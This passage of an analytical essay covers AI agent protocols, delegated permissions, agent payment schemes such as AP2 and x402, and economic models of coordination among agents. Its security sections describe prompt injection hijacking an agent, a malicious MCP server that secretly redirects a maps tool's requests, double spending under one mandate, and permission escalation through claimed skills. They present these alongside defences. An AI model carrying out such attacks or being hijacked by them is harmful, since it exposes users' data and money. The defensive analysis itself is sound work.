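Kang and Diponegoro seem to score A2A too low on human escalation, which they mark as absent. Under the specification, an agent can pause a task to request authorisation, and one of the examples is human approval before a destructive action. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. A2A doesn't define when an agent must do this, and another agent or service may grant the approval instead of a person. That still fits Kang and Diponegoro's definition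 of partial support, which would raise A2A's score to 2.

The scoring of audit logs also looks inconsistent. MCP gets its only point because its sessions keep state and its tools return structured responses. A2A gets none, although its tasks have IDs, states and timestamps. Neither protocol has a tamper-evident log, so zero for both might be fairer, particularly since MCP has now dropped sessions. These corrections change the scores by a point or so and don't affect the overall finding.

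How much the finding matters depends on the task. Someone who hires an agent to extract revenue figures doesn't need it to vote, and a low score on this scale doesn't make A2A bad at delegation. Kang and Diponegoro note that developers could add most of the missing features as A2A extensions, but that none had done so by June 2026. Developers may have neglected governance, or few of them may yet run groups of agents that make joint decisions.

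Some other omissions affect ordinary delegation more directly. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that an A2A request doesn't name the skill it wants to use and that a task has no structured statement of its objective. The paper also notes that when someone approves a paused task, the protocol doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the A2A specification's list of message and task fields supports the first two points.

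A2A traffic is harder to control than MCP traffic because A2A messages don't name the skill being requested. PayPal's gateway can block an MCP tool by its name. A gateway between two A2A agents would receive a message such as "Restart the payments service in production" and would have to interpret it before applying any rule. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the intended skill. The receiving agent would have to treat that declaration only as a limit on what the caller may do, because otherwise a caller could gain permissions just by claiming them.

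Agent Cards also have no standard field for price, success rate or typical completion time. If A finds two agents that extract figures from filings, their cards won't list price or accuracy in a comparable form, so A has to try both agents or rely on somebody else's record of their work.

### Rival standards, and agents that write their own

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025, although Kang and Diponegoro still score it separately. They describe it as a language for negotiation, in the tradition of the agent languages of the 1990s, with message types such as "propose" and "counter". *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) describes a more conventional web interface for sending messages and running long tasks. If the second description is right, Kang and Diponegoro probably shouldn't have given ACP a point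 for structured debate.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is still separate. It is a peer-to-peer design in which agents prove their identity with decentralised identifiers, which let others check an agent's public key without relying on one central issuer. In ANP's own discovery system, an indexing service can visit websites and collect their agents' descriptions, much as a search engine does, or an agent can submit its description to the index. ANP covers more of the discovery process than A2A does, but its descriptions use yet another format.

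Agents can also work out a format themselves. De Santana and Cortiz describe Agora as a protocol that translates natural language into the structured protocols that particular agents need. Two agents could begin in plain English, agree on how to lay out a revenue table, and then use ordinary code for later exchanges instead of having a model read every message.

This saves money only if the agents deal with each other often enough. If negotiating a format costs F, a plain-language exchange costs c₁ and a coded one costs c₂, the agents need more than F / (c₁ − c₂) exchanges to save money. With invented figures of $2 for the negotiation, 5 cents for a plain-language exchange and 1 cent for a coded one, they break even after 50. Agents that deal with each other only once would do better to stick to plain language. If every pair negotiates its own format, the number of formats also grows with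 the number of pairs, which shared standards were supposed to prevent. The agents could avoid this by publishing formats for others to reuse, but they would then be building a shared standard.

Agora lets model capability replace some of the infrastructure. A better model should negotiate a format more efficiently and make fewer mistakes in the code, so it would have less need for a committee to settle the format in advance. But the two agents still have to find each other and agree on a first channel before they can negotiate, and a better model can't issue itself a credential that another company will trust.

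## Identity, payment and trust between agents

Suppose Agent C, which extracts figures from company filings, gets a request from Agent A, and their owners have never dealt with each other. Before C does any work, its owner needs to know who A is acting for, whether that person authorized the purchase, whether A can pay, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. A's owner has much the same questions about C. A signed Agent Card helps only a little, because it doesn't show who is responsible for a wrong figure.

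Online shops designed their checks on buyers for people. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) explains that merchants used to have to work out whether a person was who they claimed to be and whether the card was theirs. An agent can hold its user's valid card and still buy something the user never asked for. When the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced work on agent standards in April, services had no reliable common way to check who had authorised an agent's action and with what limits. In September, its chief executive still called the question unresolved in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026).

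### Passing permission from one agent to another

Delegated authority is permission that a user gives to an agent, which may then pass some of it to a second agent. For example, an analyst might let agent A read one client's folder and spend up to $20 today. Agent A then hires agent C, which needs one file from the folder and $5 to buy data.

The easiest method is for A to share its access token with C. C can then read the whole folder and spend all $20, far more than the job requires, and the access log shows only A's token. If C uses its own account instead, the log shows C, but the data seller learns nothing about the analyst or the analyst's limits.

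A safer design gives C a new credential that names everyone in the chain and covers only the one file and the $5. No agent should receive more permission than the agent before it had:

P(C) ⊆ P(A) ⊆ P(analyst).

This rule works for reading files but not for spending money. If A hires C and D and gives each a $20 limit, neither has more permission than A, yet together they can spend $40. The limits A hands out must add up to no more than A's own limit, so somebody has to keep a running total.

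The standards handle delegation from a user to an agent better than delegation from that agent to another. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how a user authorises a shopping agent, but leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope. A2A doesn't supply the missing rules, because it doesn't define what an approval covers. Developers who want one agent to pass a purchase on to another have to write those rules themselves.

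### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance the following April. The protocol lets an agent prove that its user authorised a purchase. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Others can check a signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the signed text.

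The sample records in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* cover a pair of $199 sneakers, which an agent buys under a $200 limit while its user is away:

1. The agent drafts two mandates, AP2's term for signed permissions. The checkout mandate names the sneakers and the permitted shop, and the payment mandate sets the $200 limit. Both are "open", because there is no cart yet.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the mandates to the user. After the user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, it has them signed. These mandates expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
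3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs the cart's contents, price and return policy.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key. Each includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the signed cart, which ties the permission to that cart alone.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

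The shop receives the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate goes to the wallet, the card network and the processor. This can stop the shop from learning that the buyer would have paid $200, unless the shop also processes its own payments.

| Signed record | Who signs it | What it helps settle in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Shop | What the shop offered, and at what price |
| Open mandates | User, or the company that provides the agent | Whether the user allowed a purchase like this |
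| Closed mandates | Agent | Whether this agent accepted this cart and this payment |
| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Whether the order and the payment went through |

The signature on the open mandates may be weaker evidence of the user's approval than it appears, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign for the user. In the documentation's sneaker example, the provider's key signs the mandates. A user who denied approving the purchase would then be disputing the records of the company that supplied the agent.

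AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it, so they have ordinary code check the limits. A hijacked agent might choose badly among the permitted items, but it couldn't get a $300 cart approved. Double spending is harder to prevent. An agent that signed two carts under one mandate could spend nearly $400. The specification forbids the agent from reusing a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected, but wallets and card networks aren't required to refuse the second cart.

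None of the signatures would show that the sneakers never arrived or that C's revenue figures were wrong. AP2 makes it easier to check that a purchase was permitted, which is only one part of verification. It leaves the dispute procedure to others but supplies evidence that payment networks can use when deciding who bears a loss.

### A one-cent payment under x402

Some purchases are too small for all this. Suppose A needs one share-price history, and a server sells it for a cent. API Evangelist's *x402* describes an open protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025 and that lets A pay as part of the request, without opening an account. The x402 protocol is named after the web's 402 "Payment Required" status code, which websites have rarely used (InfoQ, 2026).

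In Stablecoin Insider's description, A requests the price history, and the server replies with status 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header that lists the price and the accepted payment methods. A's software chooses a method, signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request with the payment in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header. The server verifies the payment itself or asks a facilitator to do it. A facilitator is a service that checks and settles payments, usually in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar). The server then returns the data with a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header that reports the result of the payment.

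Those headers belong to the current version, version 2. According to x402's launch announcement, this version lets developers add a new blockchain, facilitator or payment model as a separate package without changing the protocol. Its specification also covers replay attacks, in which somebody copies a signed payment and tries to reuse it.

The payment proves that A controls a wallet with enough money in it, but not who A works for or whether that person approved the purchase. The sequence also has no step for disputing the data. For one cent this hardly matters, since A can stop buying from that server. The average x402 payment was about 32 cents, based on a month of totals in the conference slides *x402* (2026).

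It would matter for a $500 job. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that nobody can reverse a completed blockchain payment, and that whoever holds the signing key controls the money. An owner can limit the damage by keeping a small balance in the agent's wallet, and the slides add a budget and an expiry date to be checked before each payment. The two protocols can also work together, as in a sample from AP2's documentation that uses mandates to authorise the purchase and x402 to move the money.

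### Other payment schemes

*Protocol Deep Dive* compares AP2 with two schemes that appeared within a month of it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout. (IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, also abbreviated ACP, is unrelated.) Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant confirm which agent is sending a request, whereas AP2 also records what the user authorised.

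Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains the problem that Verifiable Intent addresses. A person who taps a card clearly means to pay, but an agent may be acting on instructions from days earlier.

| Scheme | Main backers | Main purpose | Version or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, now through FIDO | Prove what the user authorised | Version 0.2 |
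| x402 | Coinbase, now through the Linux Foundation | Pay for a single web request | Version 2 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | Link an assistant to a merchant's checkout | Launched September 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Show which agent is sending a request | Launched October 2025 |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, Google | Record the user's instructions and limits | Contributed to FIDO, April 2026 |
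| Intent Services | EMVCo | Share the state of long-running instructions | Draft, September 2026 |

The last row covers the running total of spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases cost $70 each, a fourth of $100 breaks the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The breach is harder to catch when the agent uses several shops, because no single shop sees the total. AP2 has a budget limit of this kind, but whoever enforces it must know about every earlier purchase.

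EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical specifications for card payments, proposes a shared service where shops, banks and others can look up what a user authorised and the current status of that instruction. The proposal is at an early stage, and EMVCo says it may add a standard way to identify the agent itself, called "Know Your Agent", in a later publication.

Merchants may need several of these schemes. In September 2026, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their agent protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). By October, Meta and the software company Sierra were developing another open standard with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (PYMNTS, 2026, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*). *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic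 Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will.

Competing standards reduce the savings but don't eliminate them. If 10 applications and 100 merchants each had to support three protocols, they would need 330 implementations instead of 110, still well below the 1,000 connectors needed to link each application to each merchant separately.

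The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which standardises checkout, makes a mixture of protocols easier to manage. A business lists the features it supports at a standard web address, and UCP's AP2 extension takes effect only if both sides support it. In *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, Saboo and Overholt (2026) build a demonstration agent for a restaurant using six protocols, two of which present the results to the user. The agent checks the restaurant's salmon stock through MCP, asks a supplier's agent for the price through A2A, places the order through UCP and authorises a $294 payment through AP2. The demonstration uses AP2's older version 0.1 and a simulated signature, so it shows how the protocols fit together but not how reliably they work.

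### What a marketplace adds to a registry

A registry can let A discover that C exists. A marketplace also helps A choose between sellers and gives both sides some recourse if the deal goes wrong.

A marketplace that handles many jobs can calculate the prices and success rates that Agent Cards lack, and rank sellers by them. Its records of past jobs also give each seller a reputation. Suppose, using made-up amounts, that C earns $1 on an honest job and could save $4 by inventing the figures. If getting caught costs C its next 20 jobs, it loses $20, far more than it saved. But if C's owner can register a new agent and win back the lost business after two jobs, cheating costs only $2. Reputation therefore deters cheating only if identities are expensive to replace. It is also easy to fake if one owner can create hundreds of agents that hire and praise each other.

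With escrow, a third party holds A's payment until A accepts the work. A2A has no acceptance step, so the marketplace has to add one. Software can release the money when the test is simple, such as whether a file opens and its columns add up. But somebody has to read the filings to check whether C adjusted its figures for restatements.

Suppose the job costs $5 and a proper check costs $3. Checking every job would add 60% to the price, while checking one in ten would add 6%. But C would then have a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $40 to outweigh the $4 C saves by cheating. Neither withholding the $5 in escrow nor the loss of 20 jobs would be enough. The marketplace would need a deposit from C or an owner it could sue.

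A marketplace also has somebody with the authority to settle disputes by ordering a refund or removing a seller. AP2's signed records would make some disputes quick to decide, such as when a shop charges more than it quoted. Disputes about the quality of the work would still need a judge who understands it, and for small jobs the judge could easily cost more than the purchase.

### Why tool servers still need checking

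A tool server can do damage without taking payment. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all the agent's privileges. A faulty or malicious server may be able to read private files or run other programs.

Security flaws seem to be common in open-source MCP servers. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scanned 222 of these servers, all written in Python and published on GitHub. They found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 (86.0%) and rated most of the 222 as high or very high risk. The scanners read the code without attacking it, so these weaknesses are suspected, and the share of servers that an attacker could exploit may be much lower. The sample didn't include commercial servers with private code, which could be more or less secure.

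Some servers are harmful by design. Bühler and colleagues describe one presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps. Its tool descriptions look harmless, but hidden code sends the requests to a different address, where an attacker could collect data or supply malware. The example comes from security research, so it shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens. An agent that reads only the tool's description cannot detect the redirection. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which users also had widespread difficulty identifying malicious servers.

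A server can behave well until people trust it and then change its tool descriptions, so one review isn't enough. This makes it harder to reduce the work of establishing trust than the work of connecting systems. A shared protocol removes the need for most of the connectors between 10 applications and 100 tools, but if each application's owner reviews every tool's server, that still takes 1,000 reviews, and the owners have to repeat them after updates. A shared auditor could reduce the number to 100 if all ten owners trust that auditor.

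Bühler and colleagues propose limiting what a server can do, so that a mistake in the review causes less harm. Their system, AgentBound, gives each server a list of permissions, much as Android does for phone apps, and blocks everything else. Under these limits, the fake maps server could contact Google's address but not the attacker's.

The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and automatically generated permission lists from their source code. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, and the developers who replied judged 80.9% of them correct without changes. Finding the errors in the rest took the time of someone who knew the server. In tests on several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of only 0.6 milliseconds.

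Permissions can't stop a server from misusing access it legitimately needs. An email server has to be able to send email, and AgentBound can't determine whether a particular message should go out. A cautious company might therefore use only servers from firms it already knows, but it would then lose much of what an open registry offers.

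## Economic models of cheaper coordination

A company that doesn't trust unfamiliar agents can do the work itself. Economists have studied this choice since Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when market prices already steer people and materials to where they are most valuable. Inside a firm, managers make these decisions instead, for example by ordering a worker to move to another department.

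Coase's answer is that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and agree a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This helps most when the buyer can't say in advance exactly what it will need, which happens more often with services than with goods.

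Coase expected the cost of managing people to rise as a firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Suppose a company can produce a revenue table in-house for $6, or buy it for $5 and spend another $2 finding the supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result. It makes the table itself, because buying would cost $7 in total. If agents cut the $2 to 50 cents, buying becomes cheaper, at $5.50. But if they also cut the in-house cost to $5.20, the company still makes the table itself.

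Coase noted in a footnote that the telephone could make firms smaller or larger, depending on whether it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work inside firms. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents. Cheaper coordination should let AI systems do more together, but they might do it through open registries and payments or inside a few large companies.

Oliver Williamson later added that markets work badly when one side has invested in something useful only with a particular partner, because the partner can then demand better terms. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies this to suppliers that tailor their services to one orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to others. Shared protocols should reduce the problem by making it easier to switch, though a supplier may still depend on that orchestrator for customers.

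### How finely to divide the work

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialise. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. Most paediatricians, for example, don't specialise in a single childhood disease. They would learn more about that disease if they did, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists.

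In their model, a team of n workers divides the tasks equally. Net output per worker is

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where B is the benefit of specialising, H is general knowledge and C is coordination cost per worker. B rises with team size because each worker becomes better at a narrower set of tasks. C rises because more people have to communicate, and each has more opportunity to shirk or hold up the others. The best team size is the point where one more member would add as much to C as to B.

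For example, if B = 10√n and C = n, the best team has 25 members and net output is 25 per worker. The table shows what happens when coordination costs halve, when general knowledge doubles the benefit of specialising, and when both happen.

| | Coordination cost n | Coordination cost n/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit 10√n | 25 members, output 25 | 100 members, output 50 |
| Benefit 20√n | 100 members, output 100 | 400 members, output 200 |

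Halving coordination costs adds 25 to the less knowledgeable team's output and 100 to the more knowledgeable team's. If knowledge (H) stands for model capability, better models and better infrastructure are complements. This result follows from Becker and Murphy's assumption that knowledge raises the gain from a larger team. The assumption has some historical support. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time Becker and Murphy wrote.

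This result may not carry over to AI agents. Becker and Murphy's workers start out identical and become different through training and practice. A copy of a language model that only reads company filings doesn't get better at it unless its owner trains it further or gives it a way to store what it learns. People also specialise because nobody has time to learn everything, but this constrains a model much less. If agents gain little from specialising, B barely rises with n and the best team is small, however easy coordination becomes.

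### The "Coasean singularity" and its side effects

Software agents could cheaply do most of the work that creates transaction costs, such as comparing prices and negotiating and monitoring contracts. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen to markets if these costs fell dramatically. They expect the boundary between what firms make themselves and what they buy to shift considerably.

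An agent can ask dozens of sellers for quotes and keep up a long negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that start bargaining in January 2026 over holiday rentals for summer 2027. Some of the benefit would come from searches and negotiations that nobody would otherwise have attempted, much as MCP makes it worthwhile to connect obscure databases to AI systems.

Agents could also make better market rules practical. The deferred acceptance algorithm, for example, matches people with jobs so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Each side has to rank its options, which is tedious for people. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its user wants, if it understands the description.

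Shahidi and colleagues also predict congestion. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, every applicant has a reason to send hundreds. Suppose 100 applicants each send 5 applications, and employers spend 10 minutes reading each one. The reading takes about 83 hours. If each applicant sends 200, it takes about 3,333 hours for the same number of jobs. Employers could use agents to read the applications, but a polished letter would no longer show that the applicant had made an effort.

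Platforms may respond by charging for posts or applications to restore some of the friction that agents removed. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, but those differences largely persisted. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. One of them, Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop.

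Rothschild writes in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that the benefits depend on whether platforms let outside agents in. Agents that talk in ordinary language could nearly eliminate friction in communication. But a platform can keep that friction high by restricting agents, and it has an incentive to, because customers who can't easily compare or leave are worth more to it. Many of the expected connections would then not exist, even with an excellent technical standard.

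### A model of coordination cost

*The Headless Firm*, by Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek, gives the most explicit account of which costs a protocol reduces. *The Headless Firm* divides total coordination cost over a period into three parts:

C = C_integration + C_verification + C_governance.

Integration cost is the work of maintaining links, such as connectors and translations between data formats. Verification is checking results, and governance covers audits and rules about where work may go. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance costs the same per task with or without a shared protocol, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

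A protocol lets each of n providers connect once instead of linking separately to every other provider, which reduces the number of links needed from as many as n(n − 1)/2 to n. For 100 providers, that is a reduction from 4,950 to 100. The actual reduction would usually be smaller because, as with connectors between applications and tools, few people would have built every possible link.

The cost of verifying one task is

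v(k) = b·k^γ + d·q·k²,

where k is the number of providers involved, and b and d set the cost of two kinds of checking. The b term covers checks on each provider's work by itself, such as whether the columns in a revenue table add up. If γ is below 1, doubling the number of providers less than doubles this cost, because people can reuse the same tests. The d term covers checks between providers, and q is the share of them whose outputs must agree. Two agents might each report accurate figures but use different financial years, so someone has to compare them.

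For a task with k = 10, γ = 0.5 and b = d = 1, the separate checks cost √10, or about 3.2. The comparisons add 5 if q = 0.05, for a total of about 8, and 50 if q = 0.5, for a total of about 53. The protocol can deliver all ten results in the same format, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the comparisons, because somebody still has to check whether the results are consistent.

The cost of verifying tasks can soon exceed the savings from maintaining fewer links. Suppose each link costs 10 units a year to maintain. The protocol saves 48,500 units a year by removing 4,850 links. Verification cancels that saving after about 900 tasks at 53 units a task, or after about 6,000 tasks at 8 units a task.

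The paper describes q both as a share of providers and as the probability that a task needs its providers reconciled. The published formula, in which cost grows with q·k², makes more sense if q is a probability. If q is a share, only q·k providers need comparing, so the cost should grow with (q·k)². Comparisons would then cost 25 instead of 50 when q = 0.5, and 0.25 instead of 5 when q = 0.05. In both versions, tightly linked work costs much more to check.

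Klein and Wieczorek warn that the advantage disappears if q grows in proportion to the number of providers in the network, but q can't keep growing that way because it can't exceed 1. A more realistic danger is that people will involve more providers in each task because connecting to them is cheap. If q stays at 0.05, going from 10 providers to 20 triples the verification cost, from about 8 to about 24. A protocol that makes it easier to divide up the work could therefore raise the verification cost.

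The model makes two testable predictions:

- Adding a provider should take about the same amount of work however many providers the network already has.
- Total coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of providers grows.

Companies could test the first prediction by comparing the hours engineers spend on each new connection, and the second by tracking coordination costs as they add agents. Nobody has tested either prediction at scale. The paper instead offers anecdotes, such as quick MCP integrations and the ease of swapping one search provider for another. In the EDGAR test, however, a replacement search often returned different filings, so an easy swap isn't enough to make providers interchangeable.

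Klein and Wieczorek founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, so they have a commercial interest in the design they describe. They disclose this, and they acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 instead of deriving it. They limit their claim to work where agents mostly read data or can undo their changes. The claim doesn't cover a bank's core ledger, where many records must agree exactly.

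### When checking is the limit

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that verification will limit the whole economy. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. If people can check 100 results a day and agents increase their output from 200 to 2,000, the share they check falls from half to 5%. Companies may use the unchecked results anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

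Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other's work may share blind spots. Suppose one agent misreads 10% of filings and a second agent checks its work but misses 10% of those errors. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, only 1% of filings will have an undetected error. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same footnotes, the figure could stay close to 10%.

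The limit matters less for work that ordinary code can check, such as a purchase under a spending cap. Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest where checking takes judgement, as with the restated revenue figures. Even there, better models may reduce the work of checking if they can present evidence that a person can review quickly.

Hydari and Muzaffar add that somebody has to answer for the result. A company can easily buy document extraction from an outside agent, but it can't as easily transfer responsibility for signing off an audit. They predict that firms will outsource work that is cheap to verify and keep control of the rest. *The Headless Firm* treats this responsibility as a cost that cheaper computing doesn't remove. If an error in a contract would cost $100,000 and happens once in a thousand tasks, the expected loss is $100 a task even if running the agent costs nothing.

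### Markets of agents or very large firms

*Going Headless?* (2026) predicts that cheaper coordination will favour markets. Customers in fields such as law and accounting used to buy a complete product because connecting separate parts cost more than the seller's premium. If an agent can connect the parts, buying them separately becomes the better deal. *The Headless Firm* makes a similar prediction for fields where knowledge changes quickly, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. It predicts that firms will grow in more stable fields.

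*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, presents a formal model of firms whose workers can be people or AI agents. The model separates competence, which raises output per worker at any size of firm, from coordination, which determines how well output holds up as the firm grows.

In the main example from Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises a weak skill, so each worker alone has a competence of 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. A general AI that scored 4 on both skills would beat any of these workers individually but would lose to the mixed team if it coordinated no better. Extra copies of the AI wouldn't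 change this, because they would still average 4.

Output per worker peaks at a firm size of

m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1,

where y is the average coordination ability. At 0.75, the best size is 6 workers, and at 0.9 it is about 16. Once y reaches 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, which favours one enormous firm over a market of small ones. AI agents might get there because copies of one model can share their full working state and pursue the same goal. Imas and colleagues stress that these are consequences of their assumptions and not forecasts.

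The same formula can be used to compare improvements in competence and coordination. From a starting point of 0.75, raising competence by 10% raises output per worker by 10%, while raising coordination by 10% raises it by 17%, once the firm has grown from six workers to nine. The two effects multiply, so improving either one raises output more when the other is high. But Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and nobody knows whether a 10% improvement in coordination is as easy to achieve as a 10% improvement in competence.

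In this economic model, coordination also includes the agents' own ability to communicate well and understand norms, which a better language model might have without any new protocol. The economic model therefore supports the importance of coordination more than the importance of MCP or A2A.

Some coordination may be hard to remove even inside a large firm. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) assumes that some decisions still need a person, so managing each worker always takes some time. If each worker takes at least 5% of a manager's time, the manager can oversee at most 20. By contrast, *Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues that Coase's choice between firm and market disappears if one computer system does the coordinating. That would also make public registries and agent payments much less important.

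### The argument for patchwork AGI

Markets already achieve things that no participant could plan alone. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, give the example of a space rocket, which depends on miners, refiners, chip makers and the people who feed and house them. They suggest that markets of AI agents could produce a similar collective intelligence once identity, discovery, interfaces and payments are no longer obstacles. Both authors work for Fewsats, a vendor in this field.

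Tomašev and colleagues develop the idea into the case for patchwork AGI. It has five premises:

1. AI systems have uneven skills, and different agents can supply what others lack.
2. Specialised agents are cheaper than a frontier model for most tasks.
3. Shared standards let agents find and combine these skills.
4. If connecting costs little, the network of agents becomes dense.
5. A dense enough network can do the full range of tasks that people do.

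The most serious objection to relying on differences in skill between agents is that one general model may come to have all the skills. A single agent can already attempt the four-agent financial report. Imas and colleagues also point out that copies of one model share the same gaps. A network of thousands of agents may therefore contain only a handful of different sets of abilities.

*Position* (2026) replies that no single learner can be perfect at every conceivable task (the No Free Lunch theorem), and that systems that route work to different agents fit real problems better. The theorem doesn't show that routing is better, because it also applies to the system formed by a router and its specialists. *The Headless Firm* replies more convincingly that specialists gain their advantage from private data and experience of a particular business. A bank's agent can see its customers' transactions,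 and a better model would not give another company that data. Agents may therefore continue to differ in what they can access even after they become similarly skilled.

Cheaper specialist models are useful only if the saving exceeds the cost of finding and checking them. Suppose a frontier model costs $4 for a job, a specialist costs $1, and coordination costs another $1. Using the specialist saves $2. If both models become ten times cheaper and coordination doesn't, the frontier model costs 40 cents and the specialist costs $1.10 including coordination. Tomašev and colleagues concede that frontier models may become much cheaper and expect specialists to keep a slight price advantage, which wouldn't pay for much coordination.

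Standards help agents connect, but Hydari and Muzaffar argue that an open protocol doesn't give every provider an equal chance of being found. The orchestrator decides which agents to rank highly, call by default or replace with its own. Skill descriptions can also be false, so an agent that finds a hundred skills in a registry may be able to rely on only the few that somebody has tested.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, the density of the network depends on transaction costs. It stays sparse if deploying agents remains expensive, but if standards bring the cost of integration close to zero, adoption could outpace safety measures. Integration is only one source of friction, however. Platforms may block rival agents, as Rothschild fears, or charge them to prevent congestion, and companies may refuse to hand over work for which they remain responsible. A better protocol won't necessarily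 remove friction that these parties have reasons to keep.

The argument is weakest in the step from a dense network to general capability. Connections also spread mistakes. If a task passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time unless somebody catches the errors. Imas and colleagues note that today's multi-agent systems still coordinate badly. The agents on Moltbook had plenty of connections but mostly ignored the hard questions.

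Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could appear suddenly when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing up tasks. This is plausible, but the orchestrator would probably run on a capable model. The standards would already be in place, and the final jump would come from better models or harnesses. Their scenario is better evidence that infrastructure and models complement each other than that infrastructure matters more than models.

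Part of the disagreement is about what counts as general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a collection of specialised experts would qualify even if it couldn't transfer ideas between fields, since much human expertise is narrow too. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more practical test: whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields. A network that only does the same work more cheaply than its best member would fail this test, even though it would have higher aggregate competence at a given cost.

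## Experiments that divide a task among several agents

Researchers can test part of the argument for patchwork AGI by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. For a fair comparison, both need the same tools and about the same amount of computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to meet these conditions on six benchmarks, including the 2025 version of the finance benchmark.

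### Which tasks gained from a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents each:

- **Independent:** The agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** An orchestrator divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** The agents exchange arguments over several rounds and settle on an answer.
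- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The experiments tested these five arrangements with nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. Prompts, tools and the budget of reasoning tokens stayed the same throughout. The table shows the success rate of single agents and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

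| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
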